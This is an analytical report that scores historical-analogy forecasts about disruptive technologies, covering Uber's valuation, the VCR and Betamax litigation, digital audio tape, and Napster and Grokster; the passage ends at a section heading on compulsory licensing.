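# How well historical analogies have predicted the fate of disruptive digital technologies

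## What it means to predict from precedent, and how such predictions are scored

Forecasting by historical analogy means predicting how a new thing will turn out from how an older, similar thing did. People use it most when a technology is young, because it has little record of its own to extend. Commentators expected file sharing to turn out like the video recorder, Facebook like MySpace, and Uber, the ride-hailing company, like several different predecessors. Enough time has passed to check many of these forecasts. The results matter now because people are forecasting the fate of artificial intelligence in the same way.

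Two estimates of Uber from the summer of 2014 show how much a prediction depends on the precedent chosen. Investors had just valued the company at $17 billion. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2014), in *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches*, valued it at about $5.9 billion. His precedent was the taxi and limousine trade, which took in roughly $100 billion a year worldwide. He estimated that this market might grow 6% a year and that Uber might win a tenth of it and keep a fifth of each fare. A month later Bill Gurley (2014), an Uber investor and board member and so not a neutral party, replied in *How to Miss by a Mile* that Uber's potential market could be 25 times larger than Damodaran had estimated. His precedent was the mobile phone. According to an article he quoted, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 to expect 900,000 American mobile subscribers by 2000, and the actual number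 was 109 million.

Ten years later, when Uber's market value was well above $150 billion, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2024) looked back at Damodaran's post. Damodaran's estimate of $5.9 billion was far too low, even allowing for growth and new investment. At 12% a year, the highest discount rate in his model, it would have grown to about $18 billion by 2024, and Uber also raised a great deal of new money over the decade.

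This does not mean that the phone was a good guide. Gurley also had local evidence, since Uber's chief executive had said that its San Francisco business was already a "healthy multiple" of the $120 million that the city had spent on taxis and limousines. That figure supported his case better than the phone story, which shows that a forecast from existing use can be too low by a factor of a hundred but not how often this happens. *Up Up and Away* (Damodaran, 2014) concedes that Gurley knew the company better, and attributes the two men's disagreement to their different stories about Uber rather than to their estimates of growth or risk.

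### Analogy, metaphor and reference class

In forecasting, an analogy is an inference that a new case (the target) will turn out as an earlier case (the source) did because the two are alike in some respect. A precedent is any earlier case offered as a guide, while "legal precedent" means a court ruling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual form of the argument: the source S resembles the target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T has Q or something like it. In a forecast, Q is an outcome. Gurley's S was the mobile phone of 1980, T was Uber, and Q was a market that outgrew every estimate based on earlier habits.

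An argument from analogy never proves its conclusion, and nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for when it supports one. Counting similarities does not work, because the similarities have to be relevant to the outcome. Sameness of colour among swans has the same logical properties as congruence among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour flock together gives no reason to expect congruent lines to cluster. The philosopher Mary Hesse also required the shared features to be causally related to the predicted feature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and from these he rightly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, although he had no causal account linking the twelve properties to that attraction.

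Technology forecasters seldom have twelve matching properties, so the causal question is the one worth asking. The jitney, for example, was a private car that carried passengers for a fare along American streetcar routes from about 1910. According to a history that Solomon co-wrote, jitneys took as much as half of the streetcars' peak-hour passengers within a few years, and the transit industry responded by securing regulations that eliminated most jitneys. Anyone who applies that history to Uber needs to know why the streetcar companies won and whether taxi owners a century later had the same means.

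The first precedent that comes to mind may also be a poor guide, because people tend to recall cases with surface similarities. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a match between systems of relations, whether or not the things related look alike. In one experiment she describes, participants had to argue for a course of action in a scenario that paralleled a popular film they had seen, though they were not told of the parallel. 70% drew on the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. Experts do better at finding cases with the same underlying structure. Still, an app that strangers use to break an industry's rules will remind people of Napster, the music-sharing service, before they have asked whether the rules or the industry are similar.

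A metaphor makes a comparison without predicting an outcome. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 comparisons for AI, distinguishes an analogy from a metaphor by "a resulting predictive or explanatory effect", but then uses the two terms almost interchangeably. That is reasonable in a study of rhetoric but unsuitable for scoring predictions. Calling data "the new oil" affects how people think about data and may well change policy, but no event could show it to be false. Lawyers use comparisons to argue how a court should classify something, not to forecast what the court will do. For example, when artists sued the makers of image generators, they called the software a sophisticated collage tool, while others compared it to an inspector who measures every artwork.

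A reference class is a set of past cases, chosen by a stated rule, whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict the outcome of a new case. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that ended in a given way. Suppose a forecaster finds that incumbents (the firms and workers whose business a new technology threatens) sued twenty online services within five years of their launch, and that courts shut down six of them. The base rate of closure is 30%, which is the starting estimate for the next service that incumbents sue. An analogy is in effect a reference class with one member, usually chosen without a stated rule.

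Forecasters who use a larger class of precedents still have to choose the class. As a check on his estimate, Damodaran also priced Uber by what investors were paying for similar companies. Applied to Uber's revenue of about $300 million, the median multiple for listed social media companies implied a value of about $2.8 billion, and the median for large private technology start-ups implied nearly $10 billion. Both classes are defensible. He remarked that changing the comparison firms was a simple way to tilt a price in any direction. If forecasters state their rule for choosing the class, readers can at least see the tilt, which they can't do when given a single well-told precedent.

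### What counts as a prediction, and who or what it is about

A prediction gets a verdict only if it has a date, names or plainly relies on an earlier case, and makes a claim that somebody could check. The last requirement excludes the most material. LAist's *LA Ride-Sharing Wars* (2014) compared Uber to the jitney as an example of "history repeating itself", but it predicted no particular outcome. A 2014 Econlib post said many cities were "on the cusp of repeating" their treatment of the jitneys, which can be checked because cities either regulated ride-hailing out of business or did not. Conditional forecasts get a verdict only if the condition came true. For example, Wharton Magazine's *Some Friendly Advice for Uber and Its Compatriots* warned against following "the path of Napster", which meant trusting that new technology always beats old law.

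Napster also shows why one verdict per prediction is too few. For Wharton Magazine's purposes it was a company whose investors lost their money. For TechSpective's *Uber Is The Napster Of Driving-as-a-Service* (2015) it was a new way of getting music that outlived the lawsuits: incumbents may win in the short term, but the future arrives anyway. The two writers could both be right, since they were talking about different things. So up to four outcomes get separate verdicts:

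- the firm: whether it survived, and how large it grew;
- the technology: whether people went on using it, from that firm or from another;
- the law: how courts, legislatures and regulators came to treat it;
- the incumbents: whether they lost the business, kept it or found a way to share in it.

A prediction is scored only on the outcomes it addressed. Damodaran's $5.9 billion valuation of Uber, for example, is not scored on taxi drivers' incomes.

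A forecast is "right" if the predicted outcome happened, and within the stated time if the forecaster gave one. It is "partly right" if it got the direction right but was far off on size or timing, or if it made a compound claim and only part came true. It is "wrong" if the outcome did not happen, and "not yet decided" if the matter was still open in December 2026. Forecasts without a deadline are also checked as of that date. This favors vague forecasters by giving them more years to be right, but inventing deadlines for them would be worse.

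A forecast is scored on its outcome, not its reasoning. If a forecaster names the wrong cause but predicts the right result, the forecast counts as right, though the analogy behind it deserves little credit. A sound analogy can also lead to a wrong forecast because of a five-to-four court vote.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored more finely with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its usual form for yes-or-no questions, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster whose average is above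 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report their probabilities honestly. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so on average nobody gains by sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

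Damodaran gave one of the few numerical probabilities. He put the chance that Uber would fail at 10%, and because Uber survived, his Brier score is 0.01, which is excellent. The same post badly undervalued the company, but the score doesn't reflect that because it covers only the question of whether Uber would fail. A single score is also weak evidence of skill. The Brier score becomes informative over dozens of forecasts, as luck averages out.

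Most predictions from precedent cannot get a Brier score because they don't state a numerical probability, so they are judged in words instead. Columnists, litigants and investors had no reason to write "70%" when "will" was more persuasive, and many were not estimating a chance in the first place. Gurley described his aim as offering "a plausible argument" that Damodaran's assumptions might be off by a factor of 25. Philosophers distinguish two senses of "plausible", since it can mean that a hypothesis has some degree of probability or merely that it deserves serious consideration. Turning a claim in the second sense into a percentage would require making up the number.

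### Where the cases come from

The cases are not a random sample. They involve technologies large enough for people to have fought over them in print or in court, they are mostly from the United States, and they depend on forecasts whose wording survives, in the forecaster's own text where possible. McKinsey's phone forecast comes secondhand, through Gurley. Spectacular errors are also more likely to be preserved than dull successes. Siegler, for example, had kept Damodaran's post in a collection of opinions he expected to look foolish. The share of these predictions that proved right therefore cannot serve as the success rate of analogies in general. The cases are better evidence of how a precedent goes wrong, because the difference that spoiled the comparison is often visible afterwards.

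### The copyright ideas that the cases need

Many of the legal predictions concern American copyright law, which gives authors the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform and distribute their work. Much of the alarm comes from the sums at stake. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a successful plaintiff can claim $750 to $30,000 per infringed work without proving actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the minimum rate, a service that infringed a million works would owe $750 million.

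Fair use is the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and "the effect of the use upon the potential market" (statute, as reproduced in SUNY Oneonta's *Fair Use*). Fair use rulings are hard to predict because no single factor is decisive, each ruling depends on a judge's view of a particular use, and a new technology brings uses that no judge has considered.

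A company may also be liable for its users' copying. Vicarious liability applies when it profits directly from the infringement and could have stopped it. Contributory liability requires intent, and in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* in March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed what can prove intent. A jury had awarded record companies $1 billion against an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were downloading music illegally. An appeals court ordered the damages to be reassessed but upheld the finding of contributory liability, which the Supreme Court reversed. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a provider is liable only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored for it, so knowledge alone is not enough. Since 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has also given online services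 a "safe harbour" from claims over their users' copying, provided that they meet conditions such as cutting off repeat infringers and, if they host material, removing it when the copyright owner sends a notice.

A compulsory licence lets anyone use a work for a set fee without the owner's permission. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Compulsory License for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* explains that once a recording of a song has gone on public sale in the United States with the owner's consent, anyone else may record and sell that song under such a licence. The idea goes back to the player piano. The Office's *The Compulsory License Provisions of the U.S. Copyright Law* recounts how the Supreme Court held, shortly before 1909, that a perforated piano roll was not a copy of the music on it, so the makers owed composers nothing. In the Copyright Act of 1909, Congress gave composers a right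 over mechanical reproduction but limited it with a compulsory licence. A prediction that the roll makers would win in court would have been correct, but within about a year the victory was worth much less. This report therefore scores legal predictions against the latest rules rather than the first ruling.

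## The video recorder and home taping

The videocassette recorder (VCR) is one of the most common precedents in arguments about digital technology. On Copyhype (2011), the copyright blogger Terry Hart collected more than two dozen articles, speeches and court briefs that quoted the film industry's attack on the VCR, nearly always beside the composer John Philip Sousa's 1906 attack on mechanical music. Their usual moral was that an industry had predicted its own ruin and then made a fortune from the machine it feared. Hollywood did make a fortune from the VCR, but the forecasts of the early 1980s were more varied than this moral implies, few of them relied on an earlier case, and the court ruling that protected the VCR has protected later recorders only some of the time.

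### What Valenti told Congress

Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in November 1975, and Universal and Disney sued the following year to stop its manufacture and sale. A trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. In October 1981 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed most of that ruling, which in theory made the owners of about three million recorders infringers. Within days members of Congress introduced bills to exempt home taping.

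Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, testified before a House subcommittee on 12 April 1982 in support of a different bill, H.R. 5705. According to the Congressional Research Service (1985), this bill also exempted households, but in return makers and importers of recorders and blank tape would pay a royalty at a rate set by a federal tribunal, and video shops would need the copyright owner's consent to rent out tapes. The royalty was in substance a compulsory licence, like the one Congress had given the makers of piano rolls in 1909.

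*Valenti on the VCR* (News on the March, 2006) reproduces a transcript in which Valenti argued that six films in ten never recovered their cost, so studios depended on the "aftermarkets" of cable, pay television, network broadcasts, syndication and prerecorded cassettes. Buyers in these markets negotiated licences, but people who taped films at home did not. Citing an October 1981 survey, he added that nearly 87% of VCR owners erased or skipped commercials, which threatened the advertising that paid for films on television.

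Valenti's most striking number, in the extracts in Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television*, came from 250 households that had recorded 93 films in three days. He reasoned that if they kept 56 of those films, the country's 2.4 million VCR households would be collecting films worth $3.2 billion a year, at $50 for a prerecorded tape. The total follows from his assumptions. (It requires about 65 million films a year; the transcript has 6.5 million, apparently because a digit was dropped.) But it wrongly treats every saved tape as a lost sale, as if each household would otherwise have bought 27 films a year for about $1,360.

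Valenti's best-known line was a reply to Charles Ferris, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who represented a coalition of recorder makers and retailers. Ferris had reportedly called the VCR the best friend that film producers ever had. Valenti answered that it was to the producer and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone". This is a metaphor, so it gets no verdict, but the sentences around it contain a forecast. Valenti expected "devastation" in the aftermarkets unless Congress acted. He also passed on a Japanese estimate that 30 to 35 million American homes would have a VCR by 1990, and noted that two-thirds of households would still not have one.

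### The precedents on the other side

Ferris and the bill's other opponents could easily have pointed out that people kept buying records after radio arrived and kept going to the cinema after television did, but the Congressional Research Service's summary of the hearings attributes no such argument to them. Ferris argued that home taping widened access to programmes and that the trial judge had found no harm to copyright owners. The economist Nina Cornell warned that the bill would create a costly new bureaucracy and raise rental prices. Eugene Kummel, chairman of the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, said that most people would not cut out the commercials and that advertisers would keep paying for audiences that included people who taped programmes.

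Lawyers and judges made more use of earlier cases. The trial judge reasoned that because Congress had not intended to stop people from taping records at home when it gave sound recordings copyright protection in 1971, it had left home video recording alone too. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the two situations were "analogous" but rejected the inference, because the statute treats sound recordings and audiovisual works as separate categories and much of the reasoning about one did not apply to the other.

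Sony's petition to the Supreme Court drew an analogy to the photocopier. In *Williams & Wilkins* (1973), the Court of Claims had let government libraries copy journal articles, and an equally divided Supreme Court had affirmed that decision in 1975. By that reasoning, copies that serve the same purpose as the original could be fair use, contrary to what the Ninth Circuit had held.

An earlier forecast about the photocopier also failed. In 1972 the copyright scholar Melville Nimmer told *Time* magazine that "the day may not be far off when no one need purchase books". Lemley (2011) quotes the remark, among similar alarms, in *Is the Sky Falling on the Content Industries?* People still buy books half a century later, so the forecast was wrong about the incumbents. Copying a few hundred pages was usually more trouble than the book was worth.

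The clearest forecast from precedent came in June 1982 from James Goodale, a media lawyer and former vice chairman of the New York Times. Goodale (1982) recounted in *Congress and Revolution In Communication* that the Supreme Court had let cable systems retransmit broadcasts without paying, and that Congress had then made them pay into a fund for copyright owners. He guessed that home recording would go the same way, and that film owners would continue to get their money, possibly from what amounted to a sales tax on recorders, but would think it too little. Legislators and lobbyists on both sides also expected some kind of law to pass before that Congress ended.

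### Audio taping and the Warner survey

Record companies had more evidence of harm than the studios did. Warner Communications' record group made its case in a March 1982 position paper, now in the Reagan Library's *Copyright (Audio and Video Issues) (2)* file. Warner's researchers had interviewed more than 2,300 people and estimated that Americans taped the equivalent of 455 million albums in 1980. At the median album price of $6.27, those albums were worth $2.85 billion, compared with legitimate sales of $3.3 to $3.7 billion.

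The headline figure was the value of what people taped, not what the companies lost. To estimate the loss, Warner asked a mail panel whether they would have bought the last thing they taped if they couldn't have taped it. Of those who taped whole albums, 40% said yes, as did 35% of those who taped single selections. Applying these shares to the 1980 quantities gives a loss of about 172 million albums, or $1.1 billion a year. That is well under half the headline figure but still about a third of legitimate sales. Only 429 of the panel were tapers, though, and the researchers acknowledged that consumers tend to overestimate what they would buy. To allow for this, they counted people who gave no answer as non-buyers.

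The Justice Department found the audio case persuasive. In testimony preserved in the Reagan Library's *Copyright (Audio and Video Issues) (4)* file, Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Rose reported that annual sales of blank cassettes had risen from 125 million in 1971 to 228 million in 1981, while sales of records and prerecorded tapes had fallen from 726 million units in 1978 to 594 million in 1981. The economy was also weak for much of the time that record and tape sales were falling. Rose advised Congress to set up a royalty for audio tape but to wait for better evidence on video, where people who recorded programmes to watch later might even be enlarging the audience.

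Warner had predicted that without a royalty, home taping would "dry up the source of new creative talent" and threaten thousands of jobs. Congress never put a royalty on ordinary cassettes, though in 1984 it addressed a smaller part of the complaint by giving copyright owners control over the commercial rental of records. American record sales rose from $3.6 billion in 1981 to about $14.6 billion in 1999, more than doubling after inflation. The forecast of ruin was wrong, but buyers were replacing their old records with compact discs in those years, and sales might have grown faster still without home taping.

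### *Sony v. Universal*

The Supreme Court heard the Betamax case twice and decided it for Sony on 17 January 1984, by five votes to four. Copyright law had no rule on when the seller of a copying machine is liable for its buyers' infringement, so Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed one from patent law. Under that rule, a seller is not liable merely because some customers infringe, if the product is capable of substantial noninfringing uses.

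The majority found that the VCR had two noninfringing uses. One was recording programmes whose copyright owners did not mind home taping, such as the children's television presenter Fred Rogers, who testified that he had no objection. The other was "time-shifting", recording a programme to watch it later, which the majority considered the VCR's main use and held to be fair use even without permission. It reasoned that time-shifting was noncommercial, that viewers could have watched the same broadcast free, and that the studios had not proved that it harmed them. The four dissenters thought that copying whole works for convenience was not fair use and that the studios should not have to prove actual harm.

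Stevens did look to earlier technologies, but for guidance on whether courts or Congress should decide how copyright applies to new ones. The Court had declined to extend the statute to piano rolls in 1908 and to cable television in 1968 and 1974, and Congress later wrote new rules for both. He concluded that courts should leave it to Congress to weigh the interests a new technology affects, and he observed that Congress might well take a fresh look at the VCR.

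That history would have misled anyone who used it as a forecast. Piano rolls and cable television both ended up under a royalty, but video recorders never did. The most likely reason is political. Piano-roll makers and cable companies were businesses, whereas a levy on recorders would have fallen on millions of voters to compensate studios for losses the Justice Department could not find. Congress acted only on the narrower problem of tape-to-tape copying. In 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* reported that Valenti had called such copying of films "a deadly virus" and asked for a device in every recorder to prevent it. In 1998 Congress required new VCRs to respect copy protection on prerecorded tapes but left off-air recording alone.

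### What happened to the studios

Nielsen estimated that about 63 million American homes had a VCR by 1990, roughly two-thirds of those with a television. That was nearly double the Japanese forecast, whereas Valenti had said two-thirds would go without. By 1986 consumers were spending $4.4 billion a year on buying and renting tapes and $3.8 billion at the cinema, according to Film Fetish, a fan site. Shops kept much of the tape money, since the VCR makers told the Senate that year that the film industry's share would be $1.8 billion. Lemley puts the revenue from VCRs and DVD players at $30 billion by 2002. His source is a speaker's biography of a home-video executive, so the figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Even so, American cinemas took only a little over $9 billion that year. The last company making VHS recorders announced in 2016 that it would stop, about forty years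 after they were introduced.

| Forecast about the VCR, 1982 | Outcome addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Valenti: devastation unless Congress acts | Incumbents | Wrong |
| Ferris, as Valenti reported him: the producer's best friend | Incumbents | Right |
| Kummel: advertisers will go on paying | Incumbents | Right |
| Japanese estimate: 30 to 35 million homes by 1990 | Technology | Partly right; about half the actual number |
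| Goodale: film owners paid from a levy, as with cable | Law | Wrong |
| Legislators and lobbyists: some law before that Congress ends | Law | Wrong |

Techdirt's *Jack Valenti's Lies* (2003) reported that Valenti had told an interviewer at Harvard that everything he predicted about the VCR had come true. Techdirt's *Watch Jack Valenti Try To Rewrite History* paraphrased a later interview in which he said that he had opposed only piracy, never the VCR itself, and that $3.5 billion a year in piracy losses had proved him right. Tape piracy was real, but in 1982 he had forecast the collapse of the aftermarkets, and home video became the largest of them. Charles Sims, a lawyer who represented the industry in internet cases, conceded in a New York Times article excerpted in Linux Today's *Is Litigation the Best Way to Tame New Technology?* that the studios "did not lose control of their products"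 through home taping.

Hart defends Valenti better than Valenti defended himself. In a review of James Lardner's history of the dispute, Copyhype (2014), he points out that only two studios sued, that Twentieth Century-Fox was signing deals to sell films on tape within months of the Betamax's launch, and that the trade association entered the fight only after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, when it asked for a royalty, not a ban. He sees the same pattern in the 1920s, and in Copyhype (2011) he quotes music publishers who praised radio while demanding payment from it. He notes that it was the broadcasters who told the Senate in 1924 that paying composers would ruin them. The broadcasters lost in court, but radio still spread from about a fifth of households in 1926 to two-thirds within ten years, so technology companies can also be wrong when they predict their own ruin.

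This corrects the caricature of Valenti as a man who wanted to ban the VCR, although Universal and Disney had asked for a ban. His forecast was still wrong. He predicted that the studios would suffer without protection, but Congress provided none and they prospered. A commenter under Hart's review made the same point, that the studios did well without a royalty or a veto over the machine's design.

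Hollywood profited from the VCR because the machine played tapes as well as recording them. Picker explains in *From Edison to the Broadcast Flag* that the VCR had a large advantage over the rival videodisc, which could only play what studios released, because VCR makers did not need the studios' consent. People who bought a recorder for television programmes could also watch rented films on it, and for most of them renting was easier than copying. The VCR is a weaker precedent for copying technologies that give incumbents nothing new to sell.

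### Digital audio tape, the contrary case

Digital audio tape (DAT) is the precedent for incumbents who want to stop a technology. DAT copies, and copies of those copies, were as good as the original, so record companies argued that nobody would need to buy the original. Senator Dennis DeConcini had sponsored the bill to exempt home video taping without any royalty ten years earlier. In August 1991 he introduced a compromise bill on audio, the Audio Home Recording Act, and in October he told a hearing that 28 senators had joined him (Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1991)). The act, which became law in 1992, required digital recorders to block copies of copies, put a royalty on the machines and blank media, and barred infringement suits against consumers over noncommercial taping of music.

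DAT soon disappeared from the mass market. Decks had already failed to catch on in the two years before the Act, which counts against Lemley's explanation that the technology flopped because Congress had put it under the control of the content industry. They were on sale in the United States in 1990, when *Consumer Reports* covered them in an article reprinted in the House Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992). They were expensive, there was little prerecorded music for them, and many likely buyers had just paid for a compact disc player.

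Lemley's argument is stronger in a second version, in which the record companies did the damage before the 1992 Act. They threatened to sue manufacturers, which delayed DAT's American launch by about three years, and they released hardly any music on the format. The Act's restrictions were probably not enough to make DAT fail. Sony's MiniDisc, with the same block on second-generation copies, sold well for years in Japan, which had its own levy on digital recorders. DAT survived in recording studios, where the Act's exception for professional equipment applied. The case is weak evidence that regulation makes a recorder fail, and somewhat better evidence that incumbents can make one fail by withholding the content it depends on.

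### How far the Sony ruling reached

A 1984 forecast that the Betamax ruling would protect later home recorders would have been right about the first portable MP3 players and about recorders housed at the cable company, but wrong about Aereo. Napster's lawyers also relied on the ruling and lost.

The MP3 player won in court mainly because of how the 1992 Act defined a recording device. The record industry sued Diamond Multimedia in 1998 over its Rio player, which lacked the copy controls that the Act required. The Ninth Circuit held in 1999 that the Rio was not a digital audio recording device under the Act, because it took its files from a computer's hard drive. The judges cited *Sony* in support, saying that moving one's own music to a portable player was like time-shifting. The record industry had wanted the Act to restrain digital recording, but the Act helped a far more disruptive device.

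ReplayTV, a digital video recorder, could skip commercials automatically and send recorded programmes to other owners over the internet. In 2001 the studios and networks sued its maker, SonicBlue, the company that Diamond had become part of. SonicBlue went bankrupt in 2003 before any court had decided the case, and the buyer of the business dropped the disputed features. TiVo, a rival that did not skip commercials automatically, escaped such a suit and thrived for years. When the satellite company Dish revived automatic skipping in its Hopper recorder, the Ninth Circuit refused in 2013 to halt it, reasoning from *Sony* that viewers' own copying was probably fair use. Dish settled with the last of the networks in 2016.

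Cablevision moved the recorder out of the home. When a customer pressed a button, a machine at the company's premises stored a separate copy for that customer. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, held that the customer made the copy, just as a VCR owner does, and that playing that copy back to one household was not a public performance. The two sides had agreed not to argue fair use or contributory infringement, so *Sony*'s main holdings were not at issue, and the VCR helped Cablevision only as a comparison on the question of who made the copy.

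Aereo built its business around that decision. It rented each subscriber a tiny antenna in a warehouse and made each one a separate recording of broadcast television, which could start playing within seconds of the broadcast. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. The majority compared Aereo to the cable systems of the 1960s rather than to the VCR. Those systems had also picked up broadcasts and passed them on for a fee, and Congress had brought them under copyright in 1976. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, recalled that the Court had come within one vote of outlawing the VCR because of similar predictions of havoc, but those predictions were little evidence of whether Aereo was more like a VCR or a cable system. Aereo suspended its service within days and filed for bankruptcy that November.

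## Napster and file sharing

Napster let people copy music from one another's computers over the internet. Greene's *Reconciling Napster with the Sony Decision and Recent Amendments to Copyright Law* reports that Shawn Fanning devised it as a nineteen-year-old college student and that fans could use it without restriction from October 1999 to March 2001. Napster's lawyers compared it with the VCR but lost in court. Others compared it with Grateful Dead concerts, piano rolls and photocopiers to predict what would happen to copyright and to the record companies.

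### How Napster worked

The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) describes the system in detail because the case depended on how it worked. A user installed Napster's software and put music files in a folder. Whenever the user logged in, the software sent the names of those files to Napster's servers, which combined them into an index of the files that online users were offering. The files stayed on users' computers. A search compared the user's search terms with the file names in the index. When the user chose a result, the server supplied the internet address of the computer that had the file, and that computer sent a copy directly to the user's.

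Napster never stored or carried any music, so it could argue that it resembled Sony, which had sold video recorders and left the copying to its customers. Napster's index of users' files weakened the comparison. Sony had no contact with a recorder after selling it, whereas Napster took part in every search, could look up what people were offering and could shut anyone out.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

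One of the two arguments that Napster's lawyers drew from *Sony v. Universal* was that its users were making fair use of music when they sampled songs before buying them or "space-shifted" by downloading music they already owned on CD. The judges replied that in the VCR case, and in their own decision on the Rio MP3 player, the copy was available only to the person who made it. A Napster user who listed a CD to access it from another computer also offered it to millions of strangers.

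The evidence of harm was different too. The studios had failed to prove that taping hurt them, but the record companies had a survey of college students and a study that found lower album sales in college markets. The trial judge accepted both. She also found that free downloads made it harder for the companies to start selling their own downloads. Napster's expert had concluded that file sharing sold more CDs than it displaced, but she gave his report no weight, partly because he had done little to oversee the survey behind it.

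Napster's second argument was that *Sony* protects any product with substantial lawful uses. The appeal judges partly agreed. They said the trial judge should have considered the system's potential uses as well as its current ones, and they refused to infer guilty knowledge from its design. But Napster knew about particular infringing files. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, had told it of more than 12,000, and a document by its co-founder Sean Parker mentioned the need to remain ignorant of users' real names "since they are exchanging pirated music". Napster was also probably vicariously liable, because its future revenue depended on attracting more users and it reserved the right to close any account. *Sony* does not protect against vicarious liability.

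Napster tried two more precedents, without success. The Audio Home Recording Act's protection for home tapers did not extend to copying by computer, so the reasoning that had kept the Rio music player legal did not protect Napster's users. Napster also asked the court to order a royalty instead of an injunction, which would have resembled a compulsory licence. The judges said this would give Napster an "easy out".

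Napster shut down in July 2001, after its filters failed to satisfy the trial judge, and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Part of the ruling against it no longer holds, because the judges based contributory liability on knowledge of infringement, which is not enough after the Cox case. Napster would probably still lose today, either on vicarious liability or because a court would consider the service tailored to infringement.

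### Grokster

Programmers responded by getting rid of the central index. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let users search one another's computers. On Grokster's network, certain users' machines, called supernodes, temporarily indexed the files of the machines connected to them. In some versions of StreamCast's program, Morpheus, each computer passed search requests on to others. Neither company ran a server that relayed the requests.

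This made them much more like Sony. A trial judge in 2003 and the Ninth Circuit in 2004 agreed, ruling that the companies were not liable for distributing software with substantial lawful uses when they had no knowledge of specific infringements that they could act on. A forecast based on the VCR would have looked correct for two years.

In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit's decision. In the majority opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice David Souter wrote that the Ninth Circuit had misread *Sony*. That ruling stops courts from presuming that a company intends infringement merely because of how it designs or sells a product, but it does not protect a company whose own words and acts show that it wants its customers to infringe. StreamCast wrote in internal emails about being ready to "capture the flood" of 32 million Napster users if a court closed Napster,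 and its chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued". Souter also noted that neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files. Both sold advertising, he added, so they earned more as people shared more.

The justices never settled whether the VCR rule from *Sony* would have saved the companies on its own. A statistician hired by the studios had found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. According to Goldman's *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, three justices led by Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the companies should lose under the VCR rule. Three others, led by Stephen Breyer, thought the remaining 10% was enough, because only about 9% of the taping in the VCR case had been of programmes whose owners allowed it. The other three joined neither opinion. The analogy failed because of how the two companies had behaved,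 which nobody could have worked out by comparing the technologies. Grokster closed in November 2005, and a trial court held StreamCast liable the following year.

### Predictions that copyright would end

John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote about Napster in *Wired* in October 2000. He predicted that "there will be no property in cyberspace" and that musicians would do better without it. His precedent was the Grateful Dead, which had let fans tape its concerts since the early 1970s and had become one of the most popular touring acts in the country. The precedent was a reasonable guide for musicians who could fill stadiums, since the tapes advertised their concerts, but a poor one for record companies, which did not sell concert tickets.

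Barlow also argued that no law can be enforced against a large population that doesn't respect it and can easily evade it. He was largely right about individual users. The record companies sued or threatened about 35,000 of them between 2003 and 2008, then gave up. But they could still enforce copyright against firms, which have addresses, investors and bank accounts. The companies that eventually replaced Napster on a large scale all paid for licences. Barlow's legal forecast was wrong, and his forecast for musicians remains untested because it depended on copyright disappearing.

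David Bowie told the *New York Times* in June 2002 that he was fully confident that "copyright, for instance, will no longer exist in 10 years". He also said that music would become "like running water or electricity" and that musicians should prepare to tour a lot, because concerts would be the only unique thing left to sell. Copyright still existed in 2012, and the Grokster ruling had made it stronger in the United States than when he spoke.

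His comparison with water and electricity was much better. Streaming services now supply nearly any song on demand for a monthly fee, but this took longer than he expected. According to the RIAA's *2015 Year End shipments memo*, streaming brought in 15% of American recorded-music revenue in 2012 and 34% in 2015. By 2024 it was 84%.

Bowie was partly right about touring. The economist Alan Krueger, who named a theory of rising ticket prices after him, found that the average price of an American concert ticket rose 82% between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose 17%. But touring did not become the only thing left to sell, because revenue from recordings recovered.

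### The compulsory licence that half arrived

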